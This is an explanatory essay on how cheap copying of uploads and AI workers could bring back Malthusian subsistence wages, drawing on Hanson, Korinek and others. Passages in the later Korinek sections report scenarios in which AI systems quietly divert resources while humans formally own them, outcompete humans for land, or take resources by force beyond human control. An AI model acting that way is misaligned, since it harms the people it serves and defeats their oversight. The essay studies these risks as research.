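# Cheap copying of digital minds and AI workers, and the return of Malthusian conditions

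## How Malthusian conditions worked and what cheap copying changes

Under Malthusian conditions, population grows until average income is only enough to maintain it. The name comes from the English economist Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834), who argued in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) that population tends to outgrow its means of support and that poverty ultimately limits its growth. Economists still use versions of his theory to explain why living standards stagnated for millennia before the Industrial Revolution.

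Since the 1990s, some economists and philosophers have asked whether Malthusian conditions could return through minds and workers that run on computers. Raising and schooling a person for work takes about twenty years, while copying a program requires only another machine to run it on. If programs could do most paid jobs, their number could grow far faster than any human population has, and competition among them might push pay down to the cost of running them. This argument is based on Malthus's account of population, which no longer describes human societies.

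### The model

*Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) sets out a standard modern version of the Malthusian model. An economy produces one good, such as grain, from land and labour. Land is a fixed factor, meaning that investment cannot increase it. Each additional farmer adds less grain than the one before, because new farmers must take poorer soil or work the same fields more intensively. The extra output from one more worker is called the marginal product of labour. In a competitive market it sets the wage, because no employer gains by paying a worker more than the worker adds. Output per worker is y = (AX/L)^α, where X is land, A is the level of technology, L is the number of workers, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly crowding reduces output per worker.

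In the other half of the model, income determines population growth. Malthus thought that poverty reduced population by raising deaths and by leading people to marry later and have fewer children. Ashraf and Galor combine both effects in the number of surviving children per adult, which rises with income. For simplicity, each child has one parent. When adults earn enough to raise more than one child each, the population grows, the land gets more crowded and income falls. When they earn too little to raise one each, the population shrinks and income recovers. Population and income stop changing when each adult raises exactly one child. The income at that point depends on the cost of a child and the share of income that parents spend on children, but not on technology.

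The table applies their equations to a better plough that raises the harvest from the same land and workers by a fifth. It sets α to one half and the resting income to 1.

| | People | Harvest | Harvest per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plough | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| The plough arrives | 100 | 120 | 1.20 |
| One generation later | 120 | 131 | 1.10 |
| Two generations later | 131 | 138 | 1.05 |
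| Three generations later | 138 | 141 | 1.02 |
| Long run | 144 | 144 | 1.00 |

More than half of the gain per person is gone after one generation. In the end the land feeds 44 more people, each as poor as the hundred who lived there before. If the farmers work for a landlord, then with α at one half, half of the harvest goes to wages and half to the landlord as rent, the income an owner receives because an input is scarce. By the time wages have fallen back to their old level, total rent is 44 per cent higher.

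Economists often call the resting income subsistence, meaning the income a worker needs to keep existing and working. In a human population, it must also cover raising a replacement. People at subsistence are not necessarily hungry. A society where people marry late or many die in towns settles at a higher income than a healthy one where people marry young, because it needs more income per person to maintain its population.

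Ashraf and Galor tested the Malthusian model by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They used the time since a region took up farming as a proxy for technology, and traced that timing to the wild plants and animals available there for domestication. Regions with better land or an earlier start in farming had much denser populations. The effects on income per person were about a tenth as large and not statistically different from zero. Estimates of income in the year 1 are shaky, so this evidence supports the model but does not prove it.

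### England after the Black Death

Plague gives a sharper test, because it removed people and left the land unchanged. *The Size of the Medieval Economy* (Broadberry, 2024) puts the population of England at 4.81 million in 1348, 2.60 million in 1351 and 1.90 million in 1450. Wages rose over roughly the same period, as the model predicts. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) found that the daily wages of unskilled building workers, adjusted for prices, rose by 161 per cent between 1270 and 1440. Then the population recovered and wages fell. By 1630 England was back at almost exactly the combination of wages and population it had in 1300, as if it had moved along a single curve relating the two.

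Yearly income fits the Malthusian model less well. People seem to have worked fewer days after the plague, and when Bouscasse and colleagues allow for that, the rise between 1270 and 1440 shrinks to 70 per cent. Broadberry, who adds up the output of farms, workshops and services instead of relying on wages, finds that output per person rose by 30 per cent at once and by about 40 per cent over half a century. Contrary to the model, it then stayed at that higher level after population growth resumed. He attributes the gap between wages and output per person mainly to a long rise in the number of days worked each year. On this account, a day's labour bought less and less, as Malthus would have expected, but households kept up their incomes by working more days.

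There are other reasons to be careful with the evidence from the Black Death. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama's *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (2022) points out that English real wages first fell by about 20 per cent, as markets broke down and prices jumped, and that wage laws then held pay down for years. The surviving records come from large building projects and large farms, whose workers were probably not typical. In Spain, where land was already plentiful and people scarce, wages and output per person both fell until the end of the fourteenth century.

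Even where the Malthusian mechanism worked, it was slow. According to Bouscasse and colleagues, a doubling of incomes added only 3 to 6 percentage points to population growth per decade. They found that after a plague, the population needed 116 years to recover half of its loss under one set of assumptions about working days, and 354 years under another.

Historians dislike the model largely because of this slowness. In ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), Bret Devereaux, a historian of Rome, accepts that general poverty eventually follows if population grows exponentially and resources do not. But he argues that the wait was usually too long to matter. Pre-modern populations grew so slowly that an invasion, an epidemic or a new technique tended to arrive before they reached the ceiling, and world population has climbed more or less continuously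 since farming began. He also argues that Malthus wrote during an unusual burst of growth, when death rates in Britain had begun to fall and birth rates had not, and mistook it for normal. Devereaux adds that many comforts have little to do with births. If two societies both eat 3,000 calories a head but only one has tiled roofs, good pottery and clean water from an aqueduct, they are still equally poor in the basic model.

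The objection about comforts reveals a real gap in a model with a single good. The objection about time is strong against anyone who uses Malthus to explain the fortunes of a particular empire, but it assumes that the Malthusian force exists and is about how fast it acts.

### Why incomes rose anyway

Bouscasse and colleagues derive a formula that puts the speed of each force in one place. In the long run, the logarithm of the wage settles at

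μ / (αγ) + a constant.

Here μ is the growth rate of productivity, α is again the importance of land, and γ measures how strongly population growth responds to income. The constant is the wage that would prevail with no productivity growth. Productivity growth raises wages and population growth lowers them, so the wage settles where the two effects balance. Wages in a Malthusian economy can therefore stay well above the floor for as long as productivity keeps growing steadily.

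Estimated productivity in England did not grow before 1600. It then grew by about 2 per cent per decade until 1800, and by about 5 per cent per decade after that. Given how important land was before industrialization and how weakly births responded to wages, productivity growth of 3 per cent per decade is enough to double the long-run wage, and 6 per cent is enough to quadruple it. Land also became less important as coal and steam supplied energy that had previously come from fields as food and fodder. The estimated value of α, which measures land's importance, roughly halved between 1760 and 1860. At the 1860 value, growth of 6 per cent per decade would eventually have raised wages nineteenfold.

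At first, population grew with the new wealth, as it had in the past. England's population rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, and that growth kept wages flat for much of the eighteenth century. But there is a biological limit to how fast humans can reproduce, and output began to grow faster than that. In the late nineteenth century, the link between income and births reversed. Richer parents had fewer children than they could have supported, perhaps because schooling had become more valuable and they preferred to spend more on each child, and perhaps also because women had gained more say within marriage. Forecasters now expect world population to peak later this century at about 10.5 billion.

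The escape from Malthusian conditions had several causes, and they are not equally secure. Faster progress and the declining role of land depended on technology, while the weak response of population to income, and the later reversal of that response, depended on human biology and family life.

### What copying removes and what it leaves

Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) was an early attempt to work out what happens to an economy when that last set of facts no longer holds. It is about uploads, which are working computer models of particular human brains and which nobody has built yet. Engineers would record each small unit of a brain and its connections, then run the whole on a computer, where it would respond to the world much as the original person did. An AI worker is a running instance of an AI system that does paid work. It comes from a training process instead of one person's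 brain, and it may or may not have experiences. AI workers already exist in large numbers. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that it ran about 10,000 AI agents at once on one mathematical problem in September 2026. Philosophers use the term digital mind for any mind that runs on a computer and may have experiences, whether it began as a brain or as an AI.

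Once a mind of either kind exists, a second running instance can start work immediately. Nobody has to pay again for pregnancy, childhood or training. Each copy still needs a computer to run on, energy to power and cool it, upkeep, and somebody willing to pay for all this. These running costs are a copy's subsistence. Shulman and Bostrom (2021), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, observe that manufacturers can build hardware quickly as long as its output covers the cost, so population changes that would take humans centuries could happen within part of one lifetime.

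Copying acts on γ in the formula. Suppose, as an illustration, that the number of workers responded to income ten times as strongly as the English population did. Productivity growth of 6 per cent per decade would then hold wages about 15 per cent above the floor, rather than at four times the floor. If the response were a hundred times as strong, wages would be less than 2 per cent above the floor. Economic growth could outpace the maximum rate of human births, but copies are limited by the output of chip factories and power stations, which rises with the economy. The conclusion is still conditional, because copying could also speed up productivity growth, buyers may not want unlimited copies, and governments may not permit them. Economic models with machines also leave open whether anything would play the role that land once did.

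The effect also depends on whose income we consider. Suppose an hour of a copy's work sells for $10 and costs $4 in hardware and energy. If the copy is an upload who owns herself, she keeps the remaining $6, less any debt for the computer she runs on. If it is an AI worker, the $6 goes to the company that operates it. As more copies enter the trade, the price falls towards $4, and both the self-employed upload and the company lose their margin. The $4 still goes to the owners of the chips, the power supply and the land under them, who are in the same position as the landlord in the plough example, and it will include rent if those inputs are scarce.

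For this reason Hanson could predict that wages would fall while total wealth rose. He thought most ordinary people could end up better off if they held shares in the firms that lent money to uploads. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was less optimistic, and in a passage quoted in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 18*, he imagined most humans in a Malthusian future as "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings". Hanson's outcome depends on how widely people own capital before wages fall, and many people now own very little besides their ability to work.

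### Selection

The Malthusian model treats everyone as alike. Where individuals differ, population growth also changes the population's makeup. Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970) gave the conditions for this that biologists still quote: individuals vary, some variants leave more offspring than others, and offspring resemble their parents. When all three hold, the traits that lead to more copies become more common. Biologists call this selection, and the definition requires neither genes nor a wish to reproduce.

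Human families meet these conditions, but a human generation is long and children often reject their parents' values. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious community in North America whose families averaged nine children for a century. If such preferences passed reliably from parent to child, the low birth rates of rich countries would be temporary, though it would take many generations to find out. Copying a digital mind shortens generations and makes inheritance close to exact, since a new copy begins with every habit and preference of its original. Lo and Zhao argue that AI systems increasingly meet the conditions too. Training produces variation, deployment multiplies some systems more than others, and the systems compete for compute, the chips and energy they run on. A company selects among models just by running more instances of whichever one earns the most.

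Cheap copying affects the least secure part of humanity's escape from Malthusian conditions, the choice to have fewer children than one can support. An upload might well make a similar choice and refuse to be copied. But her clan, meaning all the copies descended from the same original mind, would then stay small while others grew, and most workers for hire would soon come from clans that allowed copying.

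## A lawyer who can copy herself: Hanson's 1994 argument about wages

Robin Hanson wrote *If Uploads Come First* after nine years in AI research, and he later became an economist at George Mason University. He guessed that engineers would learn to copy brains before they learned to write software with human abilities. Human skill would therefore still be scarce and well paid when copying began, and investors could make money by supplying more of it.

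Hanson imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would start without them. Hanson thinks the lawyer might reasonably agree if she expected the copy to find life worth living. For that, the copy's wages, plus interest on any money she starts with, must cover some minimum standard of living.

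When lawyers earn much more than that minimum, the copy needs no money to start with, because she can borrow the price of her computer and still find life worth living while she repays it. If the computer costs $9,000 and lawyers earn $120,000 a year (both figures are invented), she could clear the debt in about a month. The original may also like the company of copies and dislike their competition. These considerations together set the lowest expected income at which she will still agree to another copy. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers the wage a little, and she keeps making copies until the wage reaches that level.

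Many uploads, perhaps most, would not want to copy themselves. Hanson grants this but argues that a few willing ones are enough to push wages down. Suppose 1,000 lawyers upload and 990 refuse to make copies. The other ten can still make as many copies as clients will hire. If one of them stops copying when the wage falls to $50,000 and another stops at $20,000, the rest keep copying. The wage ends up close to the lowest that any of the ten accepts. By then there are far more contract lawyers than before, most of the original thousand have lost their work, and a large share of the profession may be copies of one woman.

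"A few" must mean more than one, however, because a single willing upload would have a monopoly and would earn more by limiting her copies. In a footnote, Hanson says there must be enough willing uploads that they cannot successfully conspire to keep pay high. In ordinary local trades that number tends to be small, since prices fall when the second and third competitors arrive and later arrivals make little difference.

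The argument also applies to trades in which no upload has experience. If pay there exceeds an upload's minimum by more than the cost of learning the work, lenders will finance copies who intend to learn it. Hanson expected some delays because people learn most jobs by working beside others, early uploads would lack ordinary bodies (he thought janitors would be safe for longer than programmers), and a large family of copies might lack fresh ideas.

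Copying stops at one of two limits. Hanson's "limit of values" applies when almost no capable and versatile upload thinks a copy worth making at the going wage. If nobody with legal talent would accept less than $20,000 a year, pay stays near $20,000 even if a copy costs only $4,000 a year to run, and the copies can spend the difference as they like. A limit of subsistence applies when a copy cannot live on less, because any further cut in her standard of living would lower her productivity, and so her pay, by so much that she could not afford even the reduced standard. Hanson expected the limit of values to give way over time, because copying multiplies the workers who accept the lowest pay.

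### What a copy would earn

In a later interview, for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson gave a formula for the wage. Once factories can build computers for uploads quickly, he said, pay in each trade must fall to

hardware cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + extra payoff.

Hardware cost is the cost of renting and running a computer for one upload. The extra payoff is the amount needed to get two productive uploads to compete for the same kind of job. A rival clan needs this payoff because it must pay for training before it earns anything, and its arrival will lower the wage.

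Suppose hardware costs $4,000 a year, training a first-rate contract lawyer costs $1 million, 100,000 copies share that cost, and the extra payoff is $500. The wage is then $4,000 + $10 + $500 = $4,510, down from $120,000. Training is the largest expense but adds the least to the wage because so many copies share it. If only ten copies shared it, training would add $100,000 to each one's wage.

The number of copies that find work depends on the elasticity of demand for legal work, the percentage by which clients' purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. The table starts with 20,000 human lawyers and compares elasticities of 1.5 and 0.5. It keeps the training share at $10 throughout, since a different number of copies would change it by only a few dollars.

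| | Before copying | Elasticity 1.5 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly wage | $120,000 | $4,510 | $4,510 |
| Lawyers at work | 20,000 | 2.7 million | 103,000 |
| Total wages | $2.4 billion | $12.4 billion | $0.47 billion |

With the higher elasticity, about 137 times as many lawyers work as before and the wage bill rises about fivefold. With the lower one, about five times as many work and the wage bill falls to about a fifth of its old level. The wage is the same in both cases because the cost of supplying one more lawyer sets it, and that cost does not depend on how many contracts clients want. Demand determines how many copies run and how much clients spend. Wages can therefore collapse while the trade booms, and rising total spending on a kind of work does not show that its workers are doing well. In both cases, almost nine-tenths of the wage bill goes on hardware and power.

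The formula describes wages in the long run. Hanson (2000), replying to a question on a mailing list, wrote that wages would fall to roughly the cost of hardware and energy only after enough competitors had entered the market. If the first upload company held some intellectual property, it could charge more until others found substitutes.

### Loans, consent and cartels

Copies start with nothing, so they need lenders, and lenders need a way to collect. An upload might try to leave her debts with one copy while another kept the money. Hanson suggested that lenders could refuse credit to any upload whose copies had deliberately defaulted, or lend to a whole clan, provided the law allowed it. Default matters most near the end of the process, when wages are low. A copy who earns $120,000 can repay quickly, but one who earns $4,510 must hand over nearly all of it for as long as the computer lasts.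 Her lender also has little margin to cover losses.

Investors could also do without loans by renting out the computers and evicting copies who do not pay, or by owning the copies outright. Hanson listed these arrangements in his IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity* and concluded that human wages would change in much the same way under any of them. Weak loan contracts would probably slow the fall in wages but not prevent it.

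Hanson's lawyer is free to say no, but a copy that someone owns might not be. Bryan Caplan, an economist at the same university, argued on the economics site Econlib (2016) that humans would at first control which brains they copied and the copies' circumstances, so without moral or legal barriers, self-interested creators could choose docile minds and keep them as slaves. Hanson said in the io9 interview that slavery offers little profit when wages are near subsistence, since an owner must still pay to run the copy.

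His answer addresses the owners' profits but not consent, and copies' values can limit how far wages fall only if the copies can refuse to work. Competing owners would run copies at any price above the hardware cost, whether or not the copies thought their lives worth living, so slavery would bring pay down to that cost sooner. With AI workers, the operating company already decides whether to run copies, and the same economics apply without uploads. The research group Epoch AI argues that if AI can fully substitute for human labour, running it on a large scale is equivalent to a massive increase in the supply of workers.

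Clans are a more serious difficulty for the prediction that wages fall all the way. In 1994 Hanson compared uploads to software, which sells for much more than the cost of one more copy because the developer has to recover the cost of writing it. A clan might similarly decide for its members whether they copy, and limit its numbers to keep the price up. In *The Age of Em*, his book on the scenario, Hanson (2016) describes clans that bargain over pay as a unit and keep their members from competing with each other. He estimates that by the time engineers have scanned 1,000 people who compete for jobs, and have 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and its supporting utilities. In the example above, that would allow a wage of up to about $16,000. In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson says explicitly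 that pay near the hardware cost requires enough uploads willing to copy themselves and no organized effort to avoid competition.

Hanson and a reader of his blog, Overcoming Bias, debated at length whether a clan could hold its members to such a limit. The reader imagined that owners would auction each block of computing time to the highest bidder. A copy facing deletion would bid everything she earned, so somebody would always work for a cent less until the wage equaled the cost of the hardware. A clan contract forbidding this would require members to choose death over low pay, and one deserter would be enough to eliminate the margin above hardware cost. Hanson replied that the clan would pay for training and marketing and take a fraction of wages in return. A member could make a copy to fill a new job only if the job paid enough to cover that fraction. Clans that failed to enforce such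 contracts would not recover their costs and would go bankrupt.

Hanson is right that nobody will spend $1 million on training if deserters can immediately sell the same skill at the cost of hardware. But this justifies a margin only large enough to cover the training, which in the example is $10 a copy. The reader is right that a contract does not enforce itself, especially when the stolen copy is a clever person who wants to escape. Loyalty might keep some copies from deserting. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related uploads whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group.

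Even a clan that keeps perfect discipline competes with other clans. It can charge more than its costs only to the extent that it does the work better than the next-best clan, or that the next-best clan stays out of the market. The wage would stay near $120,000 only if every clan able to do the work agreed to keep it there, and each would have a strong reason to break the agreement. The dispute about discipline inside clans is therefore about whether copies earn $4,000 or perhaps $16,000. The difference is large for a copy, because it may decide whether she has any leisure. A human lawyer could not live on the lower wage and would lose most of her income even at the higher one.

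### Wages that rise before they fall

So far machines have mostly raised wages, and any argument that they will one day lower them has to explain why. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper he worked on between 1998 and 2001, fitted both effects into one standard growth model. Output is

Y = A (H + U)^α K^β M^γ.

Here H is the number of human workers and U the number of machines intelligent enough to replace them, whether uploads or AI. M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital and A is the general level of technology. The exponents measure how much each input matters. Ordinary computers make workers more productive, as a spreadsheet helps an accountant, while intelligent machines add to the workforce. Hanson assumes that the human population grows at a fixed rate, that factories can produce machines without delay, and that investors put money wherever it earns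 most.

While computers are expensive, nobody builds intelligent machines, because a human does the same work for less. The economy grows faster than the population, and wages rise with output per person. As computers get cheaper, an intelligent machine eventually pays for itself. From then on, investors keep adding machines until a worker, human or not, earns only what a machine must earn to justify its price. In the model, that wage is the machine's price times the sum of the interest rate and the yearly rate at which the price is falling. Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years, a rate of about 35 per cent a year. With interest at 10 per cent, a $9,000 machine must earn about $4,000 a year. Two years later the same machine costs $4,500, and the wage is about $2,000.

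Hanson's numerical example uses what he calls conservative values, with α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. The human population grows by 1.5 per cent a year and general technology by 1 per cent. Without intelligent machines, the world economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year and doubles every 16 years. With them, it grows by 45 per cent a year, much faster than it ever has, and doubles every 18 months. The wage falls at 35 per cent a year, so the equations imply that the number of workers grows even faster than output, doubling about every ten months.

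The fall in human wages depends on machines being able to do every job. If some customers insist on human service, so that human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05, the economy doubles every 27 months and human wages rise with world output. In a second version of the model, machines take over jobs one at a time, starting where the human advantage is smallest. Wages rise while machines do few jobs. Later they fall if the human advantage in the remaining jobs has an upper limit, and they may keep rising if it has none.

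Hanson explained the turning point in IEEE Spectrum by comparing jobs to a landscape, with the most human ones on high ground, and cheaper machines to a rising sea. Mass-produced cars flooded the saddle maker's trade but raised the pay of car designers, whose jobs were still above water. Uploads would be about as good as people at most tasks, so most jobs would be at nearly the same height, and a small further rise in the water would cover them all.

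The model gives no date for this. Hanson cited a separate projection of his, based on past changes in the growth of the world economy, with a median forecast that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. That year has passed without such a shift. His expectation that uploads would come before capable AI also looks wrong so far. He told io9 that at the pace of the time, machines would need two to four centuries to match humans in most areas of AI. Progress has been far quicker than that, and uploads still do not exist. Neither error affects his argument about wages, which requires only a cheap substitute for human labour.

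### Who owns the gains

In the hypothetical market for contract lawyers, human lawyers lose at most $2.4 billion a year. Under the demand curves used for the table, clients gain about $3.9 billion a year from cheaper legal work when the elasticity is 0.5 and about $20 billion when it is 1.5, so they could fully compensate the lawyers and still be better off.

In 1994 Hanson applied the same reasoning to the whole economy and predicted that total wealth would rise as wages fell. This wealth included land, company shares and the uploads' skills. Someone whose wealth was spread evenly over all these assets could stop working and still get richer, if enough of the uploads' wages went to repay investors. In the growth model, the incomes of people who own a constant fraction of capital rise with output, at 45 per cent a year.

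Few people own such a mixture. Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. He proposed letting people trade fractions of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. He also noted that tax laws encouraged people to put their savings into a house. Those who failed to diversify, he thought, might later demand that politicians fix the mistake, for example by taxing copies.

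The disagreement between Hanson and Caplan is mostly about whom to count. Hanson counts uploads as people, so for him the average person becomes poor. In *On Clark And Caplan*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that the few future humans who are not robots might keep a high standard of living while most of our descendants live near subsistence. Caplan restated this on Econlib (2011) as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, the economist who argued that a larger population produces more knowledge. In Caplan's version, humans live well because they own land, capital and vast numbers of robots, while the robots have only their wages. He later wrote on Econlib (2016) that the robots of *The Age of Em* would dominate humans no more than ordinary employees dominate shareholders.

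*Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism*, in ThinkProgress, changes Caplan's slogan to plenty for capital and subsistence for labour, which was Karl Marx's forecast. This version fits Hanson's model better than the original, because the model gives people no income for being human, except in jobs that customers reserve for humans. Someone who owns nothing but her labour must compete with copies who can live on far less than she can.

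Savings may not be enough either. One reader of Caplan's post on Econlib objected that land rents would become exorbitant, and that humans would still need a lot of land to live on even if factories could make their food. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson expected rents in the copies' crowded cities to exclude most humans. His growth model cannot show how high rents would rise because it has no separate term for land. It counts improvements to land among the other forms of capital, which investors can increase whenever it is profitable.

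## Humans and machines sharing fixed land: Korinek's 2018 model

*Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) models what happens when humans and machines live off the same fixed resources. Unlike Hanson's growth model, it has a separate term for land. Economists know the model from Anton Korinek's slides, which give its results without proofs. Korinek's CV (2024) still listed a later version, *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, as a working paper.

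Korinek describes humans and machines in the same terms, whereas economists usually treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects that people invest in. In his model, both absorb resources, supply labour, and grow or shrink in number according to how much each absorbs. As he told the Darden School of Business, humans consume food and machines absorb electricity, "but the basic economic function is the same". The result is a Malthusian model with two populations on the same land.

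Calling investment "machine absorption" can make ordinary statistics look alarming. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, counted the $13.9 trillion that Americans spent on consumption in 2018 as human absorption and the $3.6 trillion of investment, 18 per cent of the economy, as machine absorption. But people made those investments because they expected a return, so the figure does not show that machines were already taking resources for themselves.

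In the simplest version of the model, the economy makes a single good and a machine can do any work that a human can:

Y = T^α (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

Y is output and T is the supply of a fixed factor such as land or energy. L_h and L_m are the numbers of humans and machines, and A_h and A_m are the amounts of work that one human and one machine can do. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, is the share of output that goes to the owners of T as rent.

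A combination of human and machine population sizes can last only if output exactly covers the subsistence needs of both populations. Korinek's Malthusian frontier is the set of lasting combinations in which neither population could be larger without the other being smaller. He later renamed it the absorption frontier in his slides *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018).

### A million humans and their machines

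Suppose T = 1, α = 1/2 and A_h = A_m = 1. A human needs 1 unit of output a year and a machine needs 0.25. If we count workers in millions, output is the square root of the number of workers.

Without machines, 1 million humans produce 1 million units and consume all of them. The marginal product of labour, and so the wage, is 0.5 units, half of what a human needs. The other half comes from land rent, which the humans also receive.

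If humans own the machines as well as the land, they gain by adding machines as long as each one produces more than the 0.25 units it absorbs. The marginal product falls as workers crowd onto the land, and it reaches 0.25 when there are 4 million workers, human and machine, who produce 2 million units. This output must cover 1 unit of subsistence for each human and 0.25 for each machine. If L_h million of the workers are human, then L_h + 0.25 (4 − L_h) = 2, which gives 4/3 million humans and 8/3 million machines. Humans do the same work as machines, so their wage is also 0.25, a quarter of subsistence. The other 0.75 comes from rent, which totals 1 million units.

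If machines own everything, humans must live on their wages alone, and they die out. The land then supports 16 million machines. Between these extremes, humans and machines each keep their own wages and share ownership of the land. The table shows several such cases, calculated from Korinek's equations.

| Land owned by humans | Humans (millions) | Machines (millions) | Output (millions) | Wage |
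|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, before machines | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| All | 1.33 | 2.67 | 2.00 | 0.250 |
| Five-ninths | 1.00 | 8.00 | 3.00 | 0.167 |
| One-tenth | 0.22 | 14.43 | 3.83 | 0.131 |
| None | 0 | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0.125 |

In the model, output is highest when no humans are left. Korinek considers it a fallacy that an economy needs humans to buy what it makes. Machines need power and replacement parts, and producing these can keep all the machines busy.

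In every row with humans in it, each human receives exactly 1 unit, because any gain in the model leads to more people, as it did with the better plough. If the humans owned all the land but kept their number at 1 million, they would run 3 million machines and each would receive 1.25 units. Having fewer children still raises income per person in this economy, provided that the people who do so own the land.

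Machines that need less upkeep than humans don't always benefit the people who own them. In Korinek's model, humans gain from machines only if (1 − α) A_m / s_m is greater than A_h / s_h, where s_m and s_h are the subsistence levels of a machine and a human. In the example, the first ratio is 2 and the second is 1, so humans gain. If a machine instead needed 0.6 units, it would do a human's work for three-fifths of a human's upkeep, but even the first machine would add only 0.5 to output, so the landowners would do better without it. If such machines owned the land, however, it would support about 2.8 million of them.

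### The Iron Law of Population

Korinek next assumes that machines become steadily more productive. His proposition, which he calls the "Iron Law of Population", is that the marginal product of human labour and the number of humans both fall towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

- Humans stay at the point on the frontier where their number is highest, which Korinek equates with machines having no property rights.
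- Machines have no use for any of the fixed factors that go into the goods humans consume.
- Human labour is essential for making something that machines cannot do without.

If machines in the example become ten times as productive while humans own everything, the human wage falls to 0.025, a fortieth of subsistence, but the number of humans rises to 10.3 million because rent grows tenfold. Denying machines property rights therefore protects the human population but not human wages.

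The condition also seems stricter than it needs to be. Suppose that humans own only a tenth of the land but never lose it. They could support 100,000 people by farming that land without trading with the machines. With trade, they could support 220,000, or 1.9 million if the machines became ten times as productive. Humans in this example disappear only if their share of the land shrinks towards nothing. The Iron Law therefore also appears to assume that machines which can own property will eventually acquire nearly all of it.

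Korinek's slides from September 2018 suggest that machines could accumulate wealth faster than humans because they are more productive or more patient. Machines could also use superior intelligence to extract payments from humans, or take resources by force. Good courts might stop machines from stealing resources, but they would have no reason to stop humans from selling them.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), Korinek and Stiglitz thought that humans would be tempted to sell their land to machines, because humans may be less patient and because a machine that can earn more from a piece of land will offer more for it than another human would. Each seller might get a fair price, but sellers who spent the money would leave their descendants with nothing except their labour.

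### Can humans keep what they own?

AI workers own no land today, and the companies that run them decide how to spend what the workers earn. So the absence of machine property rights is the easiest of the three conditions to defend for now, though it could fail without any change in the law.

Korinek mentions "machine agency rents", by analogy with a company manager, who can divert some profits because shareholders cannot watch everything she does. A sufficiently intelligent machine might likewise absorb more than its upkeep while humans formally owned it. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes a similar problem in an economy where profit-maximizing firms use AI to produce goods and also to produce and promote more AI. Machines whose programming skews production towards making machines can displace machines that produce efficiently. According to the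 abstract on the blog Marginal Revolution (2023), unless AI systems are perfectly transparent, the only stable competitive outcome pushes consumption down to catastrophic levels. Human ownership is much less reassuring in that case, because the owners would have legal title to everything and still consume very little.

Korinek and Stiglitz also doubted that humans could enforce their rights against much more intelligent machines. They acknowledged that the most intelligent people have not always set property rights, and that humans could threaten to switch the machines off. But if the gap in intelligence were large enough, they expected humans would be like a two-year-old claiming property from adults. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which is about how humans could lose influence to AI step by step, cites their paper for this possibility.

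Even when humans as a whole own everything, the model doesn't specify how they divide it. If a tenth of humans owned all the land, the others would have only the wage of 0.25, which is too little to live on without help. One of Korinek's examples is the working horse, which lived alongside people for centuries until tractors made it useless in farming. Like the landless humans in this case, horses had no other income to fall back on.

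### Energy, food and the work that machines still need

Korinek and Stiglitz expected something close to the condition about separate resources at first. Machines would mainly use materials such as silicon, which humans hardly use directly, and people would gain from cheap goods. But machines also need energy and land. In a later lecture, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek pointed out that food takes a lot of energy to produce and that wages would probably fall faster than energy prices. Food could then become cheaper in absolute terms and still be harder for a worker to afford.

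Humans use well under one per cent of the solar energy that reaches Earth, as Korinek and Stiglitz noted, so energy supply could grow a great deal before it reached a physical limit. But continued growth can use up even a large margin. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) simulates a world in which energy demand from AI and from everything else grows at constant rates. In the simulation, non-renewable fuels eventually run out and supply shifts entirely to renewable sources. The growth rates are assumed, so the simulation cannot predict when this would happen. The condition that machines have no use for land, water or energy on Earth is very demanding, and I see little reason to expect it to hold while most machines are here.

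Machines still depend on human labour. Korinek estimated in the lecture that only 10 to 20 per cent of the economy is purely cognitive work. Software alone cannot lay cables or repair a power station, and if machines can do 99 of the 100 steps in making something they need, the last step can hold back the whole process. But he argued that automating cognitive work would make it far more valuable to automate physical work, and that investment would flow there. Higher wages for the last step also increase the incentive to automate it.

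Humans could also be essential to production and still decline in number. If every hundred machines needed one human technician, an economy like the example with 15 million machines would support about 150,000 humans, compared with 1 million before machines existed.

In a newer model by Lo and Zhao, AI systems that share software and infrastructure can all fail at once, and they may need people to restart them. If people prefer to restart systems that have helped them, helpful behaviour can spread through the AI population even though it uses up resources. This advantage shrinks if AI systems learn to restart themselves, and also as they multiply, because people can restart only so many. Once AI can keep growing without human help, helpful behaviour eventually disappears in the model. If unhelpful AI harms humans and AI outgrows them, the human population then declines towards zero. AI that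 cannot restart itself never causes this, since its own numbers fall when there are fewer humans to revive it. The harm to humans is an assumption of the model, but the point about dependence also applies to Korinek's condition, which protects humans only until machines have a substitute for human help.

### The Malthusian race and the tax on land

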